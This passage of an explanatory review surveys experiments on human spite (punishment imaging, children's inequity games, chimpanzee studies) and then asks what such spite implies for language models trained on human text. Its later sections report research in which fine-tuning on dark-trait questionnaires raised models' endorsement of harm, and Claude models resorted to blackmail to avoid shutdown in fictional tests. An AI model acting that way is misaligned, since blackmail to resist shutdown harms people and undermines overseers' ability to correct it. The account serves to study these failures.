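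These findings suggest another explanation for the caudate result. The caudate might have been active because the men were choosing an action to reach a goal. They could reach that goal when punishment was effective but not when it was symbolic, and they had little wish to punish when a random device was to blame. The meta-analysis *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* gives this some support. It found that when people won money, or expected to, activity within the striatum was almost entirely in the ventral part. The punishment result was in the dorsal part. Earlier meta-analyses had found both parts active, so the distinction is not firm.

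*Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that researchers also distinguish wanting something from liking it. A man might badly want to punish a cheat and get little pleasure from it. He could still be spiteful, since spite requires only that he want the harm for its own sake. But the men had already shown that they wanted to punish, both in questionnaires and by paying to do it, so the scans add little on this question.

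The activity is not specific to harm, either. In *Helping or punishing strangers*, bystanders could spend money to help someone or to punish someone else. Both choices activated the striatum on both sides of the brain, and a direct comparison found no difference between helping and punishing.

Most of these studies had between 14 and 32 participants. Small studies miss many real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Meta-analyses of brain scans can help by pooling the locations that different studies report and checking whether they cluster more than expected by chance.

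Zinchenko (2019), in *Brain responses to social punishment*, pooled 17 articles with 383 participants and expected to find the ventral striatum among the shared locations of brain activity, but did not. The analysis excluded studies that used a different scanning technology, such as that of de Quervain and colleagues, and studies that examined only selected brain regions, so it may have missed some evidence for a reward response.

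Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision-making*, compared 24 studies of the ultimatum game with 19 studies of retaliation. In most of the retaliation studies, participants chose how severely to punish an opponent who had provoked them, at no cost to themselves. Boccadoro and colleagues regard this kind of punishment as spiteful, but they found consistent brain activity across the retaliation studies in only one location, in an area linked to pain and movement. The putamen, part of the striatum, was more consistently active in the ultimatum game studies, where punishing costs money.

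This is weak evidence that costly punishment is rewarding. Most of the ultimatum studies compared unfair offers with fair ones rather than refusals with acceptances, so the activity could come from receiving an unfair offer. The retaliation studies also used varied tasks, which makes it harder to find a shared location in the brain.

### Anger and its outlets

If people punish mainly because they are angry, expressing the anger another way might replace punishment. Xiao and Houser (2005) let some responders in an ultimatum game send the proposer a written message with their decision. These responders refused unfair offers less often than those who could not write. A message costs the proposer nothing, so it should be a poor substitute for someone who only wants the proposer to lose money. But it may still make the proposer feel bad, and some responders who could write still refused unfair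 offers.

In the power-to-take game, one player decides how much of another's earnings to take, and the other can destroy those earnings before they are taken. Ibanez and Saadaoui (2022), in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, review this research and report that destruction is mostly associated with intense anger, irritation and contempt. Players feel these emotions in response to what the other player has done.

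Acting on anger may not bring the relief that people expect. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) had participants play a group game with someone who encouraged the others to cooperate and then did not. Participants who could punish this person felt worse afterwards than those who could not, although people expected punishment to make them feel better. Punishing seems to have kept the offender on their minds. If the caudate activity in the trust game does reflect expected satisfaction, the men may have been wrong about how punishing would make them feel.

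Making people angry can make them more or less destructive. Zeitzoff (2014), whose work Jeon and Mago review, ran an experiment in two cities in southern Israel. Participants could pay to destroy some or all of the income of a partner who had punished them. Inducing anger increased destruction in Ofakim, which had seen less rocket fire, and reduced it in Sderot, which had seen more. People with more personal exposure to violence were more likely to destroy their partner's income.

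Anger in Sderot may have reminded people of the rockets and made a partner's fine seem trivial, but nobody tested this. With only two cities, any other difference between them could also explain the result. The partner had punished the participant first in both cities, so the experiment is about revenge.

### People who have done nothing wrong

Among the imaging studies, those on envy come closest to examining harm against innocent people. Takahashi and colleagues (*When Your Gain Is My Pain and Your Pain Is My Gain*, 2009) asked 19 people to imagine being an ordinary student and read about other students, some of whom did much better at things the participant cared about. Participants envied these students most and had more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which also responds to conflict and social pain, when reading about them. When something bad happened to an envied student,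 participants felt more pleasure and had more activity in the striatum.

The envied students had not harmed anyone, so this pleasure was not satisfaction at seeing justice done. But the students were fictional, and participants neither caused their misfortunes nor paid for them. The imaging evidence is also fragile. In *Individual differences in envy experienced through perspective-taking involves functional connectivity*, McDonald, Becker and colleagues (2020) criticise the original study's loose thresholds. They repeated the envy task, analysed 21 people and did not replicate the cingulate result. However, they cite a meta-analysis of 44 comparisons that found activity in this area when people compared themselves with someone better off.

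*The envious brain* describes a game of chance in which participants saw how much another player won or lost. Even participants who had lost money themselves reported joy if the other player had lost more, and activity in the ventral striatum followed the same pattern. Because the other player had only been unlucky, this is fairly good evidence that people can enjoy an innocent person's loss, though they may have enjoyed it only because it left them ahead.

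Enjoying another person's loss is different from paying to cause it. When a random device decided that the partner in the trust game would keep the money, he was blameless but had 50 units more than the participant. Only 3 of the 14 men paid to punish him, and they took little from him.

A bad mood does not seem to make many more people willing to harm a stranger. Ibanez and Saadaoui showed 172 people in Montpellier pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures and then let them pay 10 units to destroy 50 of a partner's 100. Five of the 60 people who saw pleasant pictures did so, as did 6 of the 55 who saw unpleasant ones and 7 of the 57 who saw neutral ones. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase, the experiment would have needed destruction to rise from the neutral group's 12 percent to about a third. The unpleasant pictures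 were meant to make people sad, and anger might have had a different effect.

The pleasant pictures did make people less suspicious, with participants expecting 20 percent of others to destroy, compared with 27 percent after neutral pictures. Jeon and Mago describe a later experiment by Saadaoui (2024) in which a good mood could increase destruction, especially among people confident in their entrepreneurial abilities. The effect of mood on destruction therefore remains unclear.

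Outside the laboratory, people do seem to take their anger out on others who did not cause it. Ibanez and Saadaoui cite two studies that found more domestic violence and violent crime after a local sports team unexpectedly lost. But someone who lashes out in anger may have lost control rather than wanted the harm for its own sake.

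## Children and other primates

Children as young as four will give up one sweet to stop another child from getting four sweets. They may do this because they dislike having less than the other child, rather than because they want the other child to lose out, and few experiments distinguish these motives. Chimpanzees retaliate against thieves but otherwise seem indifferent to whether another chimpanzee eats.

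### Choosing between two divisions

In the simplest tasks, a child chooses between two ways of dividing sweets with another child. In *Egalitarianism in young children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) gave 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 three such choices. The partner was an anonymous child from the same school or playgroup, or from a different one. The table shows what a child with each motive would choose, listing the deciding child's sweets first.

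| Options | Generosity | Dislike of all inequality | Envy | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Either | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 or 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 or 2, 0 | 1, 1 if strong | 1, 1 if strong | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

A selfish child has no preference in the first two rows and takes 2, 0 in the third. Fehr and colleagues called children spiteful if they chose the worst outcome for the partner all three times. When the partner came from their own school or playgroup, 22 percent of 3- to 4-year-olds, 22 percent of 5- to 6-year-olds and 14 percent of 7- to 8-year-olds were spiteful. The share who chose equality in both of the first two rows rose from 21 percent in the youngest group to 60 percent in the oldest.

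Random choice may explain some of this apparent spite, so the rates may not show that children are more spiteful than the Czech and Slovak students, 1.7 percent of whom burned money at every opportunity. Selfish children who picked at random in the first two rows would choose the worse outcome for the partner in both rows a quarter of the time. About 91 percent of the youngest children took 2, 0 in the third row, so random choice in the first two would make about 23 percent of the youngest children look spiteful, which is at least as high as the rate found. The same calculation gives about 20 percent for 5- to 6-year-olds.

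Random choice explains the results less well for the oldest group. A child who doesn't care what the partner gets is as likely to combine 1, 0 with 1, 2 as with 1, 1. The published percentages imply that about 20 percent of 7- to 8-year-olds combined 1, 0 with 1, 1, while at most 4 percent combined it with 1, 2. Most of the 20 percent therefore seem to have wanted the partner to have less. But they gave up nothing for this, and in the third row the spiteful option was also the greedy one.

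Children's choices also depended on the partner's group. In the first row, children were less likely to choose equality with outsiders than with insiders. In the second, 5- to 6-year-olds overwhelmingly chose equality with outsiders but not with insiders. Wanting outsiders to have less can explain both results, unlike a preference for equality. Only boys treated insiders and outsiders differently in the second row.

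A larger study suggests that between the ages of about 3 and 6, children start to mind if a partner gets an extra sweet. In *The effects of intergroup competition on prosocial behaviors in young children*, children could choose either one sweet each or one for themselves and two for their partner. Of 122 children aged 2.5 to 3.5, 52 percent chose one each, which is close to chance, compared with 67 percent of 128 children aged 5.5 to 6.5.

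Understanding may contribute to this change. Bügelmayer and Spieß (2014), in *Spite and cognitive skills in preschoolers*, gave four allocation decisions to 214 German children aged 5 and 6. Children with higher cognitive skills made more spiteful choices, especially boys. Pacific Standard's *For Preschoolers, Spite and Smarts Go Together* attributes this to bright children grasping the idea of competition sooner. Bright children may also just choose more consistently. If a child has to make several matching choices to count as spiteful, careless answers will hide spite.

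van Wingerden, Oberließen and Kalenscher (2024), in *Egalitarian preferences in young children depend on the genders*, report that German boys aged 7 and 8 were spiteful towards other boys, particularly when an equal division would have cost them a sticker. But in that case they were choosing 2, 0 over 1, 1, which greed alone would explain. When the choice was between 1, 0 and 1, 1, boys of all ages paired with boys chose equality 48 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The finding for the oldest boys also rests on only 17 pairs.

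In another choice in the same study, children did have to give up a sticker to reduce their partner's reward. They could take 2 stickers and leave the partner 4, or have 1 each, so if they chose equality they lost 1 and the partner lost 3. Between 49 and 64 percent chose equality, depending on whether the two children were boys or girls. That is a high rate, but the partner would otherwise have had more than they did, so envy or a liking for equality explains the choice as well as spite does.

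### Refusing a sweet

Other experiments let a child accept or refuse a division. *I had so much it didn't seem fair* (Blake and McAuliffe, 2011) introduced the inequity game, in which two children sit facing each other while an experimenter puts sweets on two trays. One child pulls a green handle to deliver the sweets to both children, or a red handle to tip them all into a bowl, so that neither child gets any. Refusing 1 sweet when the partner would get 4 is like rejecting 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, with the same punishment ratio of 1 to 4. However, the partner did not propose the division, so refusing it is not revenge for an unfair offer.

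Children aged 4 to 7 refused offers that gave them fewer sweets than their partner but accepted offers that gave them more. Eight-year-olds refused both. Spite is a poor explanation for turning down 4 sweets when the partner would get 1, since the child loses four times as much as the partner.

Ulber and Tomasello (2016) raise the possibility that the younger children refused in protest against the adult who handed out the sweets. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, tested this with 124 pairs of children in Boston parks. The experimenter chose half of the divisions, and randomly drawn cards determined the rest. Children refused about as often in both cases, which suggests that they were not trying to get a better offer from the adult.

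The children could also have refused out of frustration at getting one sweet when they could see four. In a second experiment, 201 children played without a partner, and the sweets on the other tray went back in the bag. Many still refused one sweet when the other tray held four, so frustration explains some of the refusals. But children of all ages refused more often when a partner would have received the four.

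In *Children reject inequity out of spite*, McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) kept the partner in both conditions. In one, refusing took the 4 sweets away from the partner. In the other, the partner already had them, so only the child lost anything by refusing. Children aged 4 to 9 refused more often when they could deprive the partner, and the researchers concluded that they were acting out of spite. Adults showed no such difference, but a psychologist not involved in the study told Yale Daily News that adults probably care less about Skittles. In *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality in a task*, McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken (2022) later found that the kind of reward affects how often adults refuse.

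The 2014 result is good evidence that children care what the partner gets, but envy could also explain it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α measures how much someone dislikes being behind, accepting is worth 1 − 3α in both conditions. Refusing is worth 0 if the partner loses the sweets and −4α if the partner keeps them. A child with an α above one third should therefore refuse when the partner would lose the sweets but never when the partner would keep them, even if the child has no wish to harm a partner who is not ahead.

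To isolate spite, an experimenter would have to let children give something up to take sweets from someone who has no more than they do. Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn (2014) come closer to this. According to Yale Daily News, young children gave up rewards to be better off than another child, and the wish to put others in a lower position weakened with age. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* similarly reports that children sought to be ahead in situations where adults disliked being ahead. Envy does not explain why a child would give something up to turn a tie into a lead, but competitiveness might.

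The age at which spite appears therefore depends on the definition. By about age 4, at least in North America, children will give up something of their own to stop someone from getting ahead, and some young children will do so to get ahead themselves. No experiment described here shows when children start to want a harmless peer to lose something for its own sake.

### Seven societies

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) ran the inequity game with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. In all seven countries, children gave up food to prevent a peer from getting more than they did. This behavior appeared by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in Mexico. Children refused to get more than their peer in only three countries (the United States, Canada and Uganda), and they began doing so several years later than they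 began refusing to get less.

Blake and colleagues offer two explanations for why children refuse offers that give them less than their partner. Children may be applying a norm of fairness, at first only to themselves, or they may be protecting their status against competitors. If status is the reason, refusals should start earlier where children compete more. The Mexican children came from a small Maya community and mostly knew their partners, so they may have felt less competitive. But they may also have been more generous to a partner they knew, and the study did not measure competition directly.

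The behaviour appears in seven societies, and in some of them by age 4, but this does not prove that it is innate, because 4-year-olds have had years of arguments over toys and lessons about sharing. The later start in Mexico suggests that experience matters, though it could also reflect maturation, since some abilities take time to develop without being learned.

Comparisons between families have not settled how much experience matters. In the Swiss study, children without siblings were 28 percent more likely to share at a cost to themselves, and the youngest children in a family were less willing to share than those with younger siblings. The German study found no significant effect of having siblings. Families of different sizes also differ in many other ways, so even a consistent result would not show that rivalry at home makes children less generous.

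Children also start to punish on behalf of others at a fairly young age. Gummerum, López-Pérez and Van Dijk (2022) write that costly punishment of wrongdoers emerges in the preschool and early school years, citing several studies, including one by House and colleagues (2020) in six societies. In American research described in Harvard Gazette's *Fighting unfairness* (2014), 6-year-olds favoured their own group when responding to selfishness, while 8-year-olds were more likely to step in whichever group the victim belonged to. These children were reacting to bad behaviour, so we can infer little about unprovoked spite from their willingness to punish, but it does show that children learn early to regard some people as deserving a loss.

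### Chimpanzees and the collapsing table

In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) let captive chimpanzees pull a rope to collapse a table of food, after which no chimpanzee could reach the food. The rates in the results table come from Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and journalist Christine Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment*.

| Situation | How often the chimpanzee collapsed the table |
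|---|---|
| It was eating the food itself | Almost never |
| It could see the food but not reach it | About 30% |
| It could not reach the food, and another chimpanzee was eating it | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee had pulled the food out of its reach | 50% |

The second row is the baseline for frustration, because nobody else was benefiting. Collapsing was no more common when another chimpanzee was eating, so seeing another chimpanzee better off seems to have had no additional effect. Theft did make collapsing more common, and Jensen told Live Science that it made the chimpanzees extraordinarily angry. The title's contrast holds only if "spiteful" means harming someone who has done nothing wrong.

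Pulling the rope took a chimpanzee only some effort, because the food was already out of reach. In the ultimatum game, a responder who retaliates by rejecting an offer gives up food. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, concluded that chimpanzees maximise their own rewards, which for a responder means accepting any offer above zero. The two results are compatible if chimpanzees will punish a theft when doing so takes little effort but won't give up food because a division is unequal. They may still make sacrifices for revenge in some cases, as *Human and nonhuman norms*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that captive chimpanzees will do so to watch the punishment of a human who treated them badly.

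Other experiments found indifference towards chimpanzees who had done nothing wrong. In an earlier test, described in the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), chimpanzees could deliver food to another chimpanzee or to an empty room, and got nothing themselves either way. Their choices were neither altruistic nor spiteful. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees were as likely to perform an action when it blocked another's access to food as when it gave access. A chimpanzee that seems to help or harm another in such experiments may therefore only have wanted to operate the device.

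Unlike the children, chimpanzees did not punish on behalf of others. In an experiment by Riedl and colleagues, described in National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*, a chimpanzee watched a thief take food from a third animal. The observer could open a trapdoor to drop the stolen food out of the thief's reach. Observers did this no more often after a theft than after the experimenter had taken the food away.

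All these results depend on the animals understanding the apparatus. In the collapsing-table experiment they evidently did, since they hardly ever destroyed food they were eating. Other designs are more ambiguous. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment* (2024) describes a seesaw that a chimpanzee could turn to send food away from a dominant rival. A chimpanzee that left the seesaw alone might have misunderstood the device, been content with half the food or been willing to share. Turning it also gave the chimpanzee more food, so even a clear preference for denying a rival food would be selfish rather than spiteful.

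The comparison between children and chimpanzees is not close enough to establish McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken's suggestion that spite may be specific to humans. Children in the inequity game gave up one sweet to remove four from a peer who was ahead, whereas chimpanzees at the collapsing table had no food to give up. The chimpanzees were also captive, and a few captive groups may not represent the species.

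### Capuchin monkeys

In a well-known 2003 experiment, brown capuchins often refused to trade a token for poor food when a companion received something better. Refusing did not take the companion's food away, so it resembled a refusal in the impunity game and cannot be evidence of spite. The monkeys may have been trying to get a better offer from the experimenter.

Researchers also disagree about whether the companion mattered. Brosnan and de Waal (2014), who ran the original experiment, write that monkeys mostly ignored better food if they could see it but no companion received it. But McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) point out that refusals were also frequent when the better food sat in an empty cage. Both accounts could be partly right if a companion made refusals more common, as a partner did among the Boston children.

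Harm to another capuchin would be stronger evidence. According to *Chimpanzees will tug ropes to collapse the food tables of other chimps*, a one-sentence research summary from Harper's, capuchins will sabotage others just for having more food. If so, capuchins show the envy that was missing in chimpanzees, and a willingness to harm a better-off companion is not unique to humans. The sabotage would be spite in the strict sense only if the monkeys gave something up to do it and also harmed companions who had no more than they did.

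## What human spite implies about the text language models learn from

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human spite from it. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its own answers. Macé and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI system that learns to imitate people, or to infer what they want, may pick up spite. For example, if the person it imitates often retaliates for no benefit, a system with retaliation as a goal will match that person's behaviour well.

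They also describe three routes to spite that require no spiteful text. Spite might make a system's threats more credible, raise its score in training that rewards beating other systems, or arise by accident when the system learns something else. Evidence about human behaviour therefore bears directly on only one of the four routes, learning from spiteful text.

In an appendix on humans, Macé and colleagues judge that a general wish to do great harm to others is rare, that a willingness to do great harm to outsiders is more widespread, and that a wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. The experiments best support the judgement that general spite is rare. Only 1.7 percent of the Czech and Slovak students burned money at every opportunity, although burning was free.

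About half of those students would not burn a partner's money even after the partner had burned theirs, so "ubiquitous" is too strong a word for revenge if it means that nearly everyone acts on the wish. But people clearly destroy far more when they have a grievance than they do out of general spite, and the victim need not have broken any rule. In the experiment by Niszczota and Grützner, for example, British participants burned the bonuses of people who had used language models. Much of this may be spite in the strict sense. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people care more about whether a punishment fits the offence than about whether it prevents another one.

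The evidence on outsiders is more mixed. Americans destroyed more of a stranger's money when they learned which party the stranger supported, but Slovak pupils treated Roma and majority targets alike until they saw a classmate destroy money. Dividing people into arbitrary groups mostly made no difference.

People don't write about everything they do, so the text a language model learns from may not mirror their behaviour. If it did, the model would learn a good deal about retaliation and little about unprovoked harm.

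### From acts to text

Reporting bias is the gap between what happens and what people write about. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens constantly but is too obvious to mention. Similarly, people constantly leave each other alone but hardly ever write about it, for example when they walk past a neighbour's car without scratching it.

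Suppose 10 percent of people's acts toward each other are spiteful, and people are five times as likely to write about a spiteful act as about any other. Of 1,000 acts, 100 are spiteful. If people write about 5 percent of those and 1 percent of the other 900, they produce 5 accounts of spite and 9 of other acts, so spite makes up about 36 percent of the accounts. In general, if p is the share of acts that are spiteful and k is how many times likelier people are to write about them, the share of accounts that describe spite is kp/(kp + 1 − p).

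| How likely people are to write about a spiteful act, compared with other acts | If 2% of acts are spiteful | If 10% of acts are spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as likely | 0.4% of accounts | 2% of accounts |
| Equally likely | 2% | 10% |
| 5 times as likely | 9% | 36% |
| 30 times as likely | 38% | 77% |

The 10 percent is only an illustration. In daily life the share of acts that are spiteful is presumably much lower.

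None of the studies described here measures k for spite, but there are figures for deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the share of news articles that mentioned each. According to FlowingData's summary, *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News gave too much coverage to homicide and drug overdoses and too little to cancer and heart disease, relative to the number of deaths. Nieman Lab (2019) reports an earlier study of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* in which homicide was about 31 times overrepresented and heart disease about 10 times underrepresented, so a death by homicide received roughly 310 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease.

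That number shouldn't be applied to spite, because homicide is news for being serious as well as unusual, and most spite is petty. People may also hide their spiteful acts, and a victim who never learns that someone caused the damage can't write about the spite behind it. For small acts, k could even be below 1.

Written accounts are also unreliable about motives. Economists have struggled to separate spite from fear, envy and revenge even in experiments where they control everything a participant can do. Someone writing about a former spouse has no such controls and has good reason to assume the worst. So some of what writers call spite is probably something else, and they describe some real spite in more flattering terms.

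Many accounts of spite also condemn it. If nine in ten of the accounts in the 36 percent example did, only 3.6 percent of all accounts would describe spite without disapproval. A model trained on them would learn that spite is common, but also that people object to it. Revenge is probably treated more sympathetically, since many stories present it as justice. Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have endorsed extreme retribution, such as eternal torment for sinners. Text may therefore exaggerate people's approval of revenge more than their approval of unprovoked harm.

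Novelists can invent any number of malicious characters, so the amount of spite in fiction depends on what readers enjoy rather than on how often people act spitefully.

Better prediction does not remove these distortions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why using a coin toss. A model that predicts someone's reports of the tosses well will give the right odds for the coin if the person reports every toss, but if they report one result more readily than the other, even a perfect prediction of the reports gives the wrong odds.

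More text of the same kind may not help either. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studied models that learn from captioned images. It attributes their difficulty in reasoning about how events relate in time partly to how rarely captions mention this. Only 0.2 percent of the data involves such reasoning. This is only an analogy, because ordinary text includes crime statistics and psychology papers that state how common some kinds of harm are. A model can learn from those that most people are harmless, even if the stories in its training data suggest otherwise.

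### Whose text it is

Students in some cities often punished cooperators while students in others hardly ever did, so it might matter which societies produce the training text. Companies do not publish the data behind their leading models, so *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) used mC4 as a substitute, a public web collection with 3.1 billion lines of English and 0.96 billion of Arabic. If models absorbed the habits of the people who speak each language, this imbalance would favour the habits found in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, where antisocial punishment was rare, over those found in Riyadh and Muscat.

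That inference is weak. People all over the world write in English, and those who write online are no more typical of their countries than university students are. The results for students are also uncertain, since a later one-shot experiment found almost no antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey. The language of a question also doesn't determine which culture a model draws on, since models show a stronger Western bias when questioned in Arabic than in English.

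Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, also note that training text rarely discloses its writers' demographic characteristics. When a text does mention a group's identity, the writer is usually someone outside the group. They cite evidence that a model told to play a member of a group tends to resemble outsiders' descriptions of that group more than the group itself. This matters particularly for hostility between groups, because a group's enemies may have written much of what a model learns about it.

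The amount of text in a language also seems to be a poor guide to models' behaviour. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests that would shift power, and found no detectable relation between differences in refusals across languages and the amount of web text in each. Models refused most often in Hindi, though some of the other languages tested have more web text and some have less. A theory that predicts dispositions from shares of text should explain this result, even though refusing a request is not the same as harming someone.

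Researchers can measure hostility in the text instead of guessing it from the text's origin. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examined toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and emotion in two small training collections. It notes that nobody has established an exact link between the tone of a collection and the resulting model. Toxicity is also a poor measure of spite. Shouting an insult at a referee is toxic, but the speaker gives up nothing to do it. Someone spending their savings to ruin a neighbour might also write a polite letter with no hostile words in it.

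### Predicting spite and acting on it

A model that predicts human text well has to be able to predict spiteful text. Given the first half of a story about a man who poisons his neighbour's roses, it should be able to write the second half. Novelists can do this too, and the ability is weak evidence of how the model will treat people.

*A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes language models in terms of personas, meaning bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the training text. In this account, the underlying model predicts text and can produce many personas. Later training strengthens one of them, the assistant, which is roughly a new combination of personas from pretraining. The article lists sadism and spitefulness among the traits that are most important to keep out of powerful systems.

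How often spite appears in text may matter less than which traits appear with it. Suppose most spiteful characters also lie and manipulate. Training that makes a model slightly more manipulative could then make it more spiteful, even if none of the new examples involved spite. Training it to be considerate could make it less spiteful.

The theory has limits, some of which Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges. Personas may not be the right unit of analysis, and advanced systems may develop traits unlike any human ones. Extensive training by trial and error on practical tasks may shape behaviour more than the original text does. One commenter on the article objects that such training has already given models a central character of their own, so calling them mere simulators of personas is out of date. Another asks which of the countless personas in the data affect behaviour, which the theory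 does not yet explain.

### What later training changes

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested how easily a little extra training brings out dark traits. They trained copies of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, answered as a person with the highest possible score would answer them. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. Half of the target answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models could not score highly just by agreeing with everything.

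The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas in which a harmful act is wrong both by ordinary moral rules and by its consequences. The table shows how often the models endorsed the act.

| Extra training | Harm endorsed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3% |
| Narcissism | 40.3% |
| All three traits | 44.3% |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% |

Thirty-six questionnaire items are far too few to teach a model what a manipulative person is like, so the training must have drawn on something the models had already learned, presumably from human text. Whichever trait the researchers trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism in a separate questionnaire, which fits the idea that dark traits tend to occur together. Training models on the opposite answers lowered the average dark-trait score from 2.73 to 1.89 on a five-point scale.

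The behavior in these results differs from spite, because the models gave up nothing to endorse harm and nobody suffered. In the one task with payoffs, the dark models lied more often, but the lies earned them money. Lulla and colleagues also report that the training made the models so prone to short answers that they were not much use for anything else. No model received the same training with extreme answers about a neutral topic, so some of the increase in endorsed harm could be damage from the training rather than a darker persona.

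Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide evidence from Anthropic's training of its Claude models. Earlier tests had put the models in fictional dilemmas, such as discovering an engineer's affair just before the engineer was due to shut the model down. Some models responded with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the models to act on their own. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would.

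Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the Claude character. The researchers also generated documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a model on both using the same method as in pretraining. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

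Blackmail to avoid being shut down is selfish rather than spiteful, but the experiment is the best evidence here that text about characters can change how a model acts. It also suggests that stories about machines may matter more than anything humans do. A model could learn from realistic accounts that people are rarely spiteful and still behave maliciously because fictional AIs often do. But nobody removed the science fiction from the original training data to see whether the blackmail disappeared, so the idea that science fiction contributed is a plausible guess. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure which features of the new stories mattered.

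Later training can also use material other than stories. Training the model on about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Improvements from this kind of training and from the added documents lasted through a further stage of trial-and-error training.

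Spite could also come from the people who supply examples and judgements for later training. The developer can select and instruct this small group, so spite in the wider population is a poor guide to what they will teach. Vengefulness is a more likely problem than spite, since a person who would never praise unprovoked cruelty might still prefer an answer that gives a wrongdoer what they deserve. Macé and colleagues suggest telling these people how to handle conflicts and filtering what they produce.

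### Models in the same games

Recent experiments, all on models released in 2025 or earlier, do not fit well with the idea that language models simply inherit human dispositions. If they did, they should play economic games much as people do, refusing some low offers, retaliating fairly often and rarely harming anyone without provocation.

In the ultimatum game, three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested would accept less than people do, the exception being a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to accept 1 dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs. A spiteful or vengeful responder would reject such a low offer, but the result is weak evidence of good nature because textbooks teach that a rational responder accepts any positive offer, and GPT-4o may have been repeating that.

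The models' answers also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Switching from open answers to multiple choice significantly changed 55 percent of the results across models and games. Assigning the model a persona, such as an occupation, changed about half of the results for responders in the ultimatum game.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows the average minimum share of the pot that models accepted, and how often they paid to punish someone who had not cooperated with them or with another player.

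| Model | Lowest share accepted | Punished for themselves | Punished for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79% | 100% |

GPT-4o almost always punished on another player's behalf but seldom on its own behalf, the opposite of what a vengeful player would do. The other models were less one-sided. All of them presumably learned from similar kinds of text, so the differences must come largely from how their developers trained them. Reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones in every family tested, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that they become free-riders in public goods games. Such selfishness reduces costly revenge as well as generosity.

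Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a third-party punishment game with four models and 1,017 people. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply when the split of 30 points changed from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, and stayed about as high for more unequal splits. People punished more when the split was less fair, and less when punishment cost more. Cost had less influence on the models. This looks like rigid enforcement of a rule rather than spite, because a spiteful player would have had no reason to spare those who divided the points equally.

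The only result that resembles antisocial punishment comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), in which groups of Qwen 2.5 models played the game from the sixteen-city study. In three of the six model sizes tested, the punishment a player received rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 points for each extra token they contributed. In two sizes there was almost no relationship, and the largest model punished low contributors more.

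The three models may not have picked up antisocial punishment from people. They punished higher contributors more, a pattern Andrews did not find in any city in the study. Revenge probably causes much of the antisocial punishment among humans, but the models did not retaliate. The punishment they received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they gave in the next.

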